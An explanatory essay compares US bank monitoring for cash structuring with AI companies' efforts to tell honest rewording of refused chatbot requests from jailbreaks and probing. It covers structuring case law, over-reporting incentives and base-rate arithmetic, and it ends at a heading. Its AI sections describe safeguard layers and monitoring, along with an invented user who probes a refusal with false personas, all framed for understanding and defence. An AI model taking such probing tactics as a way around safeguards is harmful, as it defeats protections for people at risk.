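# Telling legitimate reformulation apart from adversarial probing of AI safeguards: lessons from financial monitoring

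## Two systems that watch for evasion

An artificial intelligence (AI) safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, run filters on what users send and what the models write back, and act against the accounts of people who break the rules. Users who meet a refusal often reword their request, some because the system misunderstood them and others to find a wording that gets through. Banks in the United States have faced a similar problem for decades. They must by law report large cash transactions to the government, so a customer with something to hide has a reason to keep each deposit small, but many honest customers also make small deposits.

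A cash deposit of more than $10,000 triggers a bank report. Two shopkeepers might each deposit $9,000 in cash on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The bank's records of the two would be identical, even if one was depositing the shop's takings from a good week and the other had split $27,000 into three deposits to avoid the report.

Two chatbot users with different intentions can also leave matching records. A nursing student and someone who wants to poison somebody each ask what dose of a common medicine becomes dangerous. The chatbot refuses, and each asks again in other words, adding that the question is for a nursing course.

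These four people are invented, and real records seldom match so closely. The close match isolates the difficulty. The honest shopkeeper differs from the evading one, and the student from the poisoner, in what they were trying to do, which neither the bank nor the AI company can see directly.

### What a bank does

The duty to report goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks meet it chiefly through two kinds of report, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for its bank examiners. A bank files a *currency transaction report* (CTR) whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. Neither shopkeeper reaches that figure on any day, so the bank files no CTR on either.

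A *suspicious activity report* (SAR) is a confidential report to the authorities that a transaction may involve crime or evasion, and deciding whether to file one takes judgment. The relevant form of evasion here is *structuring*, which means arranging cash transactions for the purpose of evading a reporting requirement, usually by splitting a sum into parts below the threshold. Structuring is unlawful in itself, and its definition depends almost entirely on purpose. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the bank regulators, repeats the regulation's wording that the transactions may be "in any amount", at one institution or several, on one day or many. Without the purpose requirement, the definition would cover many retailers' ordinary cash transactions.

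The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the federal bank regulators' shared examination manual, describes the stages between a deposit and a SAR. The process usually starts with an *alert*, an automatic flag that a person or a second system has yet to review, but an employee who notices something odd can also start it. Bank software can flag cash transactions just below the reporting threshold, for instance between $7,000 and $10,000. It can also flag smaller transactions, say $3,000 each, that add up to $30,000 within fifteen days. With these settings, both shopkeepers trigger the near-threshold filter on Monday, but their $27,000 total stays just under the cumulative one. A bank that looked only for daily cash above $10,000 would miss them both, and the FFIEC uses such a filter as its example of one that needs refining.

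A member of staff then compares the alert with what the bank knows about the customer, such as their line of business and how much cash the bank would expect it to bring in. An alert can have many innocent causes. A house sale, an inheritance or a gift can put an unusually large sum into an account. For this reason, the thirty days a bank normally has to file a SAR start when it has looked into the alert and knows of suspicious activity or has reason to suspect it, not when the software raises the alert.

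An individual or a committee decides whether to file. In a case like the shopkeepers', the bank must report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed transactions totalling at least $5,000 to evade the reporting rules. FinCEN and the regulators confirmed in October 2025 that deposits at or near $10,000 do not meet that test on their own. The bank therefore need not report either shopkeeper based on the three deposits alone. It would need further evidence, such as the evading shopkeeper asking the teller how much he can deposit without paperwork. The bank does not have to confirm its suspicion before reporting it, because law enforcement is responsible for finding out whether a crime lies behind the cash. The FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to focus more on whether the bank's process is sound than on individual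 results.

If a bank keeps filing SARs on the same customer, it has to consider closing the account. It decides by its own standards, though a law enforcement agency may ask it to keep the account open. The bank is never allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a report.

### What an AI company does

AI companies also layer their safeguards. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a Help Net Security article on the International AI Safety Report, describes how developers across the industry combine safety training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and tools for tracking use after release.

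The innermost layer is the model's own training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models to refuse instructions that could meaningfully enable violence while still answering neutral questions asked for factual or educational reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that the line between the two can be subtle. Training can also make a model's answers depend less on guessing the user's intent. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a safety document for the model of that name, describes a method called safe-completions, which trains the model to keep its output safe instead of sorting users' intentions into good and bad. The model can then answer a sensitive question in general terms and leave out the details that would help an attacker. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives it instructions that also make its answers depend little on the user's story at both ends of the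 range of risk. Claude should tell a person who asks about illegal drugs which interactions are dangerous and what an overdose looks like, and it should decline to give technical details that enable weapons however the person frames the request.

The dosage question falls between those extremes, where the story does matter and so do the outer layers, which include filters around the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company runs a number of *classifiers*, AI models that each look for one type of violation during the conversation. When a classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions behind the scenes that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make the filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate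 its policies, and relax them after a period with few or no violations. Anthropic adds that the filters sometimes miss violations and sometimes flag harmless content. If they wrongly counted a few of the nursing student's questions as violations, her next question could face stricter filtering than her first.

A message that looks harmless alone can look different as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several. Trained staff at OpenAI therefore read flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI explains that automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent. Anthropic detects some of the same patterns automatically by summarising individual interactions, then analysing the summaries for problems that show only in aggregate.

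The response to a confirmed violation resembles the bank's last step, except that the user usually hears about it. OpenAI may send a warning, suspend the account temporarily or close it, and users can appeal. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists a gentler option for developers who build on its Gemini models, in which Google may email the developer to understand the use case. An AI company reviewing the student's messages may have little other information, unlike a bank reviewing the shopkeepers' deposits, which has the shop's details on file. Asking is one of the few ways the AI company can learn more.

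### Four words for asking again

Everyday talk about "getting around" a chatbot runs together several things that need separate names.

A *reformulation* is any new attempt at a request after a refusal or an unhelpful answer, whatever the motive. The student and the poisoner both reformulate, so calling a request a reformulation doesn't accuse the user of anything. The company can identify one from the record alone.

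A *clarification* is a reformulation that adds true information about what the user wants or why. The student clarifies when she writes that she is studying for a nursing exam, but the poisoner who types the same sentence does not, because it is false in his case. Nobody can tell the two apart by reading the sentence more closely, because its truth depends on who wrote it.

A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make an AI system give help that its safeguards should have withheld. The poisoner's sentence is a crude jailbreak, but the student's second message isn't one, even if it works, because it corrects a mistaken refusal to give her a textbook answer.

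People often reserve the word "jailbreak" for something more elaborate. Anthropic's guidance on Claude's conduct contrasts jailbreaks, which take users a lot of effort, with easier moves such as offering context that may be false. In its example, which is close to the student's, a user says that, as a nurse, they will sometimes ask about medications and potential overdoses. Claude cannot check this. Refusing may be unhelpful and paternalistic, but answering may endanger a user who is at risk. Anthropic favors answering, with care, unless the business deploying Claude has instructed otherwise or the context makes the claim implausible. Defining jailbreaks by effort is practical because effort is visible. A page of invented role-play designed to confuse a model is easy to recognize, while a short lie can look the same as a true statement. But a definition based on effort would treat the poisoner's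 lie as ordinary conversation, so the definition has to include purpose, even though that makes it harder to apply.

*Probing* is a series of attempts to learn where a safeguard fails. Unlike a jailbreak, it takes more than one attempt and aims to learn about the safeguard as well as to get the answer. If the poisoner sends his one lie, fails and gives up, he has tried a jailbreak but has not probed. If he comes back as a pharmacist, then as a novelist, then as a worried parent, changing a detail each time to see which version gets furthest, he is probing. The student might also send four messages, naming her course, then the chapter, then the exam topic. If each is true and she only wants the model to understand her, she is clarifying, and the number of messages is little evidence of probing.

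### A rule, and what people do about it

The bank and the AI company would both like to act on people's intent, but they cannot observe it. They instead write rules that trigger on something they can observe, which is an amount of cash for the bank and the content of a message for the AI company. Some people who learn of a rule then change what they do. The changed behaviour is evidence of a sort, but its meaning depends on the same intent that could not be observed.

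The evading shopkeeper's three trips to the bank are significant only because of where the CTR threshold now stands, and Congress could move it. *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reported on a Senate bill that would raise the threshold from $10,000 to $30,000. The $10,000 threshold was still in force in July 2026, when members of Congress were urging the Treasury to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Under a $30,000 threshold, a $9,000 deposit would be far below the limit, and the shopkeeper could deposit his whole $27,000 on Monday without triggering a CTR.

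One limit of this comparison greatly affects what AI companies can borrow from financial monitoring. The honest shopkeeper does nothing in response to the reporting rule and may never have heard of it. If the bank could learn that a customer had chosen an amount *because of* the rule, it would know most of what it needs to, since arranging deposits to avoid the report is itself the wrongdoing. The honest student and the poisoner, by contrast, both write their second messages because of the refusal, so reacting to it doesn't distinguish them. The poisoner is at fault because he wants help that the safeguard should withhold. A company that treated rewording as the chatbot equivalent of structuring would penalise people for a natural response to being misunderstood.

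The reporting threshold is public to the dollar, but no company publishes a comparable figure for how much a chatbot will tell a stranger about drug doses, so users mostly find that boundary by having a request refused. This gives an attacker a reason to probe and leaves an honest user guessing at what went wrong. The rules also affect honest people differently. The bank accepts the shopkeeper's deposit whether or not it files a report, while the student goes without her answer until a person or an automated system approves her request.

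### Adversarial behaviour without harmful intent

Some people who try to defeat a safeguard want to strengthen it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the company's work with expert *red teamers*, who try to bypass all of its defences as a determined and well-resourced adversary might. Anthropic invites outsiders to test its defences through a bug bounty, a standing programme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses. These testers are skilled, and they deliberately spend long sessions probing the safeguards with prompts that are jailbreaks by any definition.

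*Adversarial behaviour* is trying to get past a safeguard, and *harmful intent* is wanting to hurt someone with what the safeguard blocks. Either can occur without the other. If the chatbot had answered the poisoner's first plain question, he would still have intended harm but would never have needed to evade anything. If the student, annoyed by her third refusal, started swapping words to see which one triggered the filter, she would be probing without intending any harm.

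Company rules forbid adversarial behaviour itself, much as the law on structuring forbids evasion whether or not the cash is connected to another crime. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars attempts to circumvent safety protections, and OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the reasons for a warning. These rules make sense because a company can sometimes show that a person was working around a filter even when it could never show what the person wanted the answer for. But detecting a jailbreak does not establish its purpose. A red teamer under contract can explain herself in advance, while a hobbyist who probes from an ordinary account out of curiosity will look very much like the poisoner in the logs.

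## When purpose makes the offence: the law of structuring

The two shopkeepers made identical deposits, but only the one who split his $27,000 to avoid a report committed a federal crime. To convict him, a prosecutor has to prove that he split the money for that purpose, and American courts have spent nearly forty years working out what counts as proof.

### What the prosecution must prove

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids three things when done "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules: causing a bank not to file a report, causing it to file a false one, and structuring a transaction. Helping someone else to structure is also an offence, as is a failed attempt. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of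 a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

In *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, divided the structuring offence into three elements. One is that the customer knew banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, because nobody can set out to evade a rule they have never heard of, however unusual their deposits look.

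Structuring can involve any amount, any number of banks or days, and one person or several. The FFIEC's *Appendix G* tells bank examiners that it can occur even if no single bank receives more than $10,000 on any single day. Otherwise, a customer could escape the offence by carrying $9,000 to a different bank every morning. A CTR depends on one day's cash, so these deposits would never trigger one, and no bank would have failed in its duty. However, the Senate committee that reported on the offence in 1986 explained that a person who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500 does nothing wrong, since nobody would have had to report the $2,000.

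The last element is the purpose of evading the report. The same committee gave the example of a person who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's checks (checks that a bank draws on its own funds) at two different banks. This is structuring if the person does it so that neither bank will file a report, but a person "conducting the same transactions for any other reasons" commits no offence.

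Structuring can be an offence even if the money was lawfully obtained. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the cash came from crime, though evidence that it did can help to show why someone wanted to avoid a report.

### The gambler and the cashier's checks

Before 1987 no federal statute expressly prohibited customers from splitting their cash to avoid a report. Prosecutors sometimes charged them under general laws against concealing facts from the government, and appeals courts disagreed about whether those laws applied. Congress created the structuring offence in 1986 to settle the matter. But it left the criminal penalty in an older clause covering anyone "willfully violating" any of the reporting rules, which led to eight years of litigation over the word *willfully*.

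The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) began on October 20, 1988, when Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report of the payment. An official explained that the casino had to report cash above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the full amount without reporting anything. The casino then supplied a limousine and an employee to accompany him to nearby banks.

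The banks told Ratzlaf that they too had to report cash above $10,000. So he bought $9,500 cashier's checks, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife each tried to buy one, but they cancelled when they heard that the bank would file a report. He paid the casino $76,000 in these checks, and a few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more.

The government did not claim that the cash came from crime. Ratzlaf admitted that he had known about the reports and had split the money to avoid them, but he disputed the judge's instruction to the jury. The judge had told the jurors they must find that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but need not find that he knew the splitting was illegal. They convicted him, and he received a fine and a prison sentence.

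The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, started from the text. The offence already required a purpose of evading reports, so *willfully* would be redundant if it meant no more than that. She concluded that the defendant had to know he was breaking the law. The government argued that this extra proof was unnecessary because ordinary people do not structure innocently. Ginsburg replied that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A small business owner who fears a tax audit, and knows that the tax authorities can see the reports, might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once. Another person might keep deposits small because they fear the reports would attract burglars, or because they don't want a former spouse to learn about the money.

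People lawfully arrange their affairs around other legal thresholds. The Court explained in 1873 that a person could pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks to escape a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more. At the time of *Ratzlaf*, a donor could give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day, and stay within the annual limit on untaxed gifts in both years.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought that Ratzlaf had acted willfully in the ordinary legal sense. Ignorance of the law is normally no defence, and anyone guilty of structuring knows by definition that the government regulates large cash transactions, so he has fair warning. Blackmun also rejected the comparison with taxes. Congress expects people to plan around the many thresholds in the tax code, and the system still works when they do, but a customer who evades a cash report "completely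 deprives" the government of the information the report exists to supply. In his view, Congress had therefore decided that structuring for this purpose "is not innocent conduct".

The two sides also disagreed about whether the nervous business owner was guilty under the government's reading. The government's lawyer had conceded that she would be, unless she had a special exemption. Blackmun doubted it, writing that if she had legitimate business reasons for going to the bank often, she was not structuring for the purpose of evasion. But in Ginsburg's example she has no such reason, and goes twice a week because she doesn't want the tax authorities to see a report.

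### What Congress changed

The dissenters' reading became law within the year. Since September 23, 1994, the structuring offence has had its own penalty clause, which omits the word *willfully*. According to *Structuring*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, many pending cases had to be dropped between the ruling and the amendment because investigators had generally not looked for evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal. People with old convictions also petitioned the courts to undo them. For conduct since the amendment, the manual explains, prosecutors need only prove that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reports. The defendant must still have known that the reports existed, because no one can set out to evade reports they don't know about.

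Two brothers benefited from the old wording just before it disappeared from the cases. Shakeel Ahmad, a Washington taxi driver, and his brothers ran a business sending money home for other Pakistani immigrants. In September 1989 he deposited $18,400 in cash, and his bank manager explained that she would have to report it but did not have to report deposits under $10,000. After that, every cash deposit the brothers made was below $10,000. One brother later tried to deposit $9,800 into each of two accounts. When the manager mentioned a report, he told her "no report".

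In *United States v. Ismail* (1996), the Fourth Circuit held that this evidence "undoubtedly proved" that the brothers knew the rule and meant to avoid the reports. But it reversed the structuring convictions of Ahmad and one of his brothers, because the manager had never told them that splitting deposits was a crime and nothing else showed that they knew. The same evidence would have been enough to convict them if they had acted a few years later.

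### Proof without a confession

Few customers say "no report" to a bank manager, but some come close by changing a transaction as soon as they hear about the form. In a case that FinCEN describes, a man handed a teller two stacks of $10,000 to deposit into his personal and business accounts. When the teller started on a CTR, the man took $100 off each stack. He was convicted for that deposit, among others. All but two of the transactions in the case were between $9,000 and $9,900.

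A reduced deposit is weaker evidence of intent to evade reporting if the customer did not know what the form was. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Baydoun* (1993), a teller had told Nader Baydoun only that a deposit above $10,000 would require a "form". Baydoun, who had brought $16,700, deposited $3,000 and paid in the rest in small amounts over the next two days. The Second Circuit later recounted that the judges found no evidence that he intended to deprive the government of anything, because the teller had not said that the form was a government report.

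Often the only evidence is the bank records. William MacPherson, a New York City police officer, owned rental properties. Someone injured at one of them sued him for $2.5 million, and he had no insurance against the claim. Over the next few years he sold property and withdrew $220,000 in cash, apparently to keep the money out of reach of a judgment. In September 2000 he settled the case for $27,000 and began putting cash back in the bank. In under four months he made 32 deposits totalling $258,100, none above $10,000. On six days he deposited $9,000 at each of three banks.

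A jury convicted MacPherson, but the trial judge set the verdict aside for lack of evidence that MacPherson had known about the reports or meant to avoid them. The Second Circuit restored it, holding that a pattern of deposits like his "may, by itself" allow a jury to infer both knowledge and intent. He had held the cash for years, so nothing about the way he earned it called for 32 deposits. Making them took a great deal of trouble, and the obvious benefit was that each one stayed below the threshold. The appeals judges did not need to know why he wanted to stay below it, and they declined to guess.

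They had some other evidence of what he knew. Citibank had filed CTRs on his earlier withdrawals, and a manager testified that she normally filled in the form with the customer sitting across the desk.

Amounts just below $10,000 strengthen this kind of inference, but a jury can draw it without them. The same court had earlier upheld the conviction of a man whose group, in one month, used $117,000 in cash to buy $1,000 money orders at banks all over New York City. Money split in this way may reach a bank only later, so the FFIEC tells banks to watch for deposits of money orders with consecutive numbers, the same handwriting or the same small mark.

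These cases do not show that a pattern proves guilt. A court reviewing a conviction must read the evidence in the prosecution's favour and ask only whether any rational jury could have convicted. Because that test so strongly favours the prosecution, the reversals are more informative than the convictions that survive.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Taylor* (2016) is the more instructive of two such reversals. Dewey Taylor owned a liquor store in Buffalo that did its business in cash. On each of seven days over twenty months, he split more than $10,000 in cash into separate deposits. On one of those days, he put $9,800 into the store's account and $1,000 into his own. He conceded that a jury could find he knew about the reporting rule.

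But Taylor had nearly always handed the deposits to the same teller within minutes of each other, and his credit union's policy was to add such deposits together and report the total. Over the same period he had also made seventeen single deposits above $10,000, including two of $10,100. Someone trying to stay under a $10,000 threshold would be unlikely to deposit $10,100. The judges held that a pattern implies consistent behaviour, found none, and threw out all seven structuring convictions. They also observed that most structuring convictions upheld on appeal had involved evidence of intent besides the transactions.

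In the same decision, the court upheld Taylor's conviction for conspiring to distribute cocaine. He had cash to deposit and knew the rule, but the way he made the deposits still did not show that he was trying to evade it.

On two short trips to California in 2013, Ashley Thomas made 34 withdrawals at 28 bank branches, each under $10,000 and together more than $200,000. The Ninth Circuit still reversed her structuring convictions in *United States v. Thomas* (2018). Other people had deposited the money, and a day or two later she withdrew roughly the same amounts. No evidence showed that she had chosen the amounts or knew why anyone had chosen them.

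One judge would have upheld the verdict, noting that Thomas had opened two new accounts just before the first trip and had given false and inconsistent explanations to a teller and a tax investigator. That is a strong argument, given how much courts defer to juries. Still, the majority seems right that a pattern is evidence about the person who designed it, who may not be the person who carries it out.

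### Reasons for keeping a deposit small

The offence requires the purpose of preventing a report. The customer's reason for wanting to prevent it is the motive, and the Second Circuit held in MacPherson's case that the prosecution need not prove a motive.

It helps to keep them apart by asking whether this customer would still keep deposits below $10,000 if the reporting threshold rose tomorrow to the $30,000 in the Senate bill. If so, the report probably had little to do with it. (Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that an increase in the threshold was under consideration, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).)

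A shop that takes in $9,000 a day and banks it every evening is not structuring, because it has not split anything and would make the same deposits if the reporting threshold were higher.

The insurance case is harder to prove but just as easy to decide. A grocer's policy might cover cash only up to $10,000, so she goes to the bank whenever the safe gets close to that figure. She knows about the reporting rule, she keeps each deposit below $10,000 on purpose, and her records show a series of deposits between $9,000 and $10,000. Yet she is trying to stay insured, and she would do the same if the reporting threshold were $30,000. The lack of a report is a side effect, even if she is aware of it. Her motive falls under the Senate committee's "any other reasons". The deposits alone don't reveal that motive, so somebody has to ask her and then read the policy.

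Whether a customer who dislikes paperwork is guilty of structuring depends on what he thinks he is avoiding. Baydoun knew only that there was a form, but Mark Simon, a stockbroker, knew that the form was a report. In one week in 1989, Simon deposited more than $130,000 at eight Citibank branches across Brooklyn and Long Island. He told the agent who arrested him that he wanted to conceal the money from the government and avoid the "$10,000 special form". His lawyer suggested that he had only wanted to avoid filling it in. The Second Circuit majority in *United States v. Simon* (1996) said a jury could reject this explanation, because driving to the branches took far more effort than the form would have.

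Suppose the jury had believed him. A man who knows that the form is a government report, and splits his cash to avoid the form, still intends to prevent a report. He is probably guilty under the wording of the offence, even if his reason is mundane. If the threshold were $30,000, he would stop splitting sums smaller than that.

Since 1994, the motives in Ginsburg's sympathetic examples have not excused structuring either. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Beidler* (1997), the defendant admitted splitting cash to avoid reports but said he was worried about small-town gossip. The court upheld his conviction. Another defendant, Gibbons, asked his bank for one check for more than $52,000, then asked for six smaller ones when he heard about the report. He later explained that he was hiding the money from his ex-wife, but the Eighth Circuit treated that motive as immaterial.

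An older decision, from the Third Circuit in 1992, points the other way. The court held that a jury could accept as legitimate the explanation of a man who had received a large cash gift from an eccentric old woman and deposited it in small amounts. His explanation was that he wanted to protect her privacy and feared burglars would find out how much cash she kept in her house. The decision is hard to reconcile with the later view that motives don't matter, if he feared the report itself.

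Like the man afraid of gossip, a drug dealer who splits deposits to hide his profits is guilty of structuring because he meant to avoid the report. His drug dealing gives a jury another reason to believe he had that intent, and it can double the maximum sentence.

### Punishing people who harmed nobody

Critics of the offence object to this equal treatment. The man afraid of gossip took nothing from anyone. He may have paid all his taxes, and he may not have known that splitting a deposit was a crime, because nothing about depositing modest sums suggests that it could be. Since the amendment he has faced up to five years in prison, and Congress also allowed the government to seize structured money without proving willfulness.

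The usual defence of the rule is that a reporting requirement is useless if anyone may avoid it. If honest people could lawfully split their deposits, so could money launderers, and investigators would receive reports only about people who hadn't bothered to. An exception for harmless evaders would not solve this, because the government would first have to find out whether a crime lay behind the cash, which is the purpose of the reports. The rule also places little burden on honest customers, since the bank takes their money either way.

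This is a good argument for prohibiting evasion, but it does less to justify convicting people who did not know about the prohibition. A law that punished only those who carried on after a warning from a teller would still protect most of the reports. Evasion also does not always deprive the government of the information, though Blackmun claimed that it does. Simon paid everything into one account in his own name, so Citibank totalled his deposits each day and reported them, and those reports led to his arrest. The argument for convicting people regardless of what they knew comes from the Justice Department's experience in 1994, when prosecutors had to abandon cases because they could not show what defendants knew about the law. Congress chose a rule that prosecutors could apply, and accepted that it would cover some people whom there was little reason to punish.

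### From deposits to prompts

In all these cases the pattern of deposits is evidence of a purpose, and the purpose makes the conduct criminal. MacPherson's 32 deposits would have been lawful if he had made them to satisfy an insurer. An AI company can separate pattern from purpose in the same way when it looks at a series of reworded prompts. The series is not itself a violation, and the company still has to ask what explains it.

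The courts' reasons are more useful for judging reworded questions than the deposit patterns are. MacPherson's deposits counted against him because he went to trouble that no innocent aim seemed to explain. People usually have an innocent reason to reword a refused question, so the number of attempts is much weaker evidence of bad intent than the number of $9,000 deposits. Rewording counts against a user when it would not help anyone understand him, as with the poisoner's changes of profession.

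The counterpart to Taylor's $10,100 deposits is a user who keeps naming the drug and asking the question openly. Someone testing the filter would have reason to disguise both. Thomas's case is relevant to copied prompts, because someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a web forum did not design it and may not know which safeguard its author was trying to defeat.

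## Suspicion, over-reporting and false positives in banking

A jury can convict a customer of structuring only if the prosecution proves knowledge and purpose. The bank has to decide whether to report that customer long before any trial, with less information and by a much lower standard. If banks waited for proof, investigators would hear about few cases in time to look into them, but reporting earlier means that some of the reported customers will be innocent, like the honest shopkeeper.

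### What counts as suspicion

A bank must file a SAR when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a customer is evading the reporting rules. It knows about the evasion if the customer has told a teller, and it suspects evasion if an employee has looked at the deposits and thinks evasion is likely. A bank can have *reason to suspect* even if nobody there suspected anything, because a regulator can later conclude that the bank should have noticed warning signs in its records.

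Some customers meet the standard for suspicion only because they dislike giving out personal details. In interviews for *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), many bank representatives told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that such customers may cancel a transaction or break it into smaller ones when a teller asks for the details a currency transaction report (CTR) requires. This looks like structuring, and may be structuring, so the bank has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) that includes the customer's personal details.

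The October 2025 guidance makes it easier for a bank to decide against filing. FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that amounts near $10,000 do not require a filing on their own, and told banks that they need not document a decision not to file. FinCEN had previously encouraged but not required such notes. If a bank still wants a record, a short statement is usually enough.

The guidance also corrects banks' more expensive habit of conducting a separate review of a customer three months after filing a SAR. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over the years banks came to treat the suggestion as a requirement. FinCEN now says that they can rely on their ordinary monitoring to detect whether the activity continues.

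None of this changed the law. Banks had spent years on work that the law never required, and economists have a theory about why.

### Why banks report too much

The theory comes from *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), named after the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that his cries became useless. The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may or may not be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, and it then receives a high or low signal that is right more often than not. After seeing the signal, it can pay again to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

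A bank in this position files whenever the fine it expects for staying silent is larger than the cost of filing:

chance of laundering × chance the government discovers it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one transaction in ten is laundering and that the signal is right nine times in ten. A high signal then means a 50% chance of laundering, and a low signal about 1.2%. Suppose also that monitoring a transaction costs the bank $20, reporting one costs $100, and the government finds out the truth about 2% of unreported transactions. If the fine is below about $21,000, the bank risks it rather than pay for monitoring. Between $21,000 and $410,000, the bank monitors and reports only the transactions with a high signal, which is what the government wants. Above $410,000, the bank reports everything, because even a 1.2% chance of laundering is too risky to leave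 unreported.

Reporting everything is as uninformative as reporting nothing, because the government can no longer tell which transactions the bank found suspicious. In the model, the government investigates in proportion to the chance of laundering. When reports are selective, it can concentrate on the reported transactions, and with these numbers it prosecutes 74% of the laundering. When the bank reports everything, the government has to spread its effort evenly, and the share falls to 16%, the same as with no reports at all. Takáts proves more generally that excessive fines reduce prosecutions to the level expected without any monitoring by banks.

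Takáts treats banks as informants rather than criminals. Very large fines may deter criminals, but they lead informants to report too much. He therefore recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report so that banks pay for false alarms too. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates more harmful crimes more intensively, which already makes a bank more likely to be fined for a missed report.

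The model leaves out an important part of a real SAR, the written account of what the customer did. Its bank can only file or not file, while an investigator reading real SARs can use these accounts to sort strong reports from weak ones. Extra reports still take time to sort, but they destroy less of the information in the good ones than they do in the model.

As evidence, Takáts points to the decade before 2006 in the United States. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, with AmSouth Bank paying $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million for failing to file SARs. Banks filed more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell and estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. One false report from these years named Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. These trends fit the model, but they could also reflect a change in prosecutors' priorities after the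 attacks of September 2001.

Research on Italy gives conflicting answers about over-reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reporting before and after official inspections. Banks filed more reports after being inspected, especially when the authorities then took action, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied the years 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to judge risk for themselves instead of applying fixed criteria. They concluded that Italian bankers probably did cry wolf, filing more false reports but missing fewer cases. They inferred the fall in missed cases from their model, because undetected laundering can't be counted directly.

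Pressure on banks therefore seems to produce more reports, but the evidence that it makes the reports worse is weaker. Takáts's account of the incentives is still persuasive, because missing a launderer can cost a bank millions in fines, while filing a needless SAR takes some staff time. A bank that also writes up every decision not to file has even more reason to file. The 2025 guidance removes that part of the problem but does not address the fines.

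An AI company creates the same incentive if it disciplines its reviewers every time they miss an attacker but never for restricting an honest user. The reviewers will learn to restrict anyone they have doubts about.

### When the offence is rare

Even a bank with no fear of fines would mostly flag honest people, because the *base rate*, the share of a population doing the thing being looked for, is low.

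Imagine a bank with 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 structure their deposits. Its software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else. That sounds accurate, and it produces these results:

- 900 of the 1,000 structurers, correctly flagged
- 19,980 of the 999,000 other customers, wrongly flagged

The bank has now flagged 20,880 customers, of whom 900, about 4.3%, are structuring. That is about 22 false positives for each structurer flagged. The software wrongly flags only a small share of honest customers, but the bank has 999 honest customers for every structurer.

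Catching more structurers would hardly improve the accuracy of the flags. If the software caught all 1,000 but still flagged 2% of innocent people, only 4.8% of its flags would be correct. With the original detection rate, cutting the share of innocent people flagged to 0.2% would make 31% of flags correct. When an offence is rare, the accuracy of a flag depends mostly on how seldom the detector flags innocent people.

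The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a customer is structuring are 1 to 999. The software is 45 times as likely to flag a structurer as anyone else (90% against 2%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 45, to roughly 1 to 22. A later piece of evidence multiplies them again. If an employee then reviews every flag, passes on 90% of the structurers and clears 90% of the others, 810 structurers and 1,998 other customers remain. Only 29% of the people the bank would report after this review are structuring.

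This second improvement depends on the employee having information the software lacked. An employee who sees only the same list of deposits will tend to make the same mistakes, but one who knows that the customer runs a grocery, or who has read her insurance policy, can clear her. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company looking for people who probe its safeguards, though the company usually has less of this outside information.

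The harm from the 19,980 wrong flags depends on what the bank does next. A customer loses nothing if an employee looks at her deposits for two minutes and takes no further action, but she loses a great deal if the bank freezes her account. Discussions of false positives in banking often use the same words for both outcomes.

### Four things called a false positive

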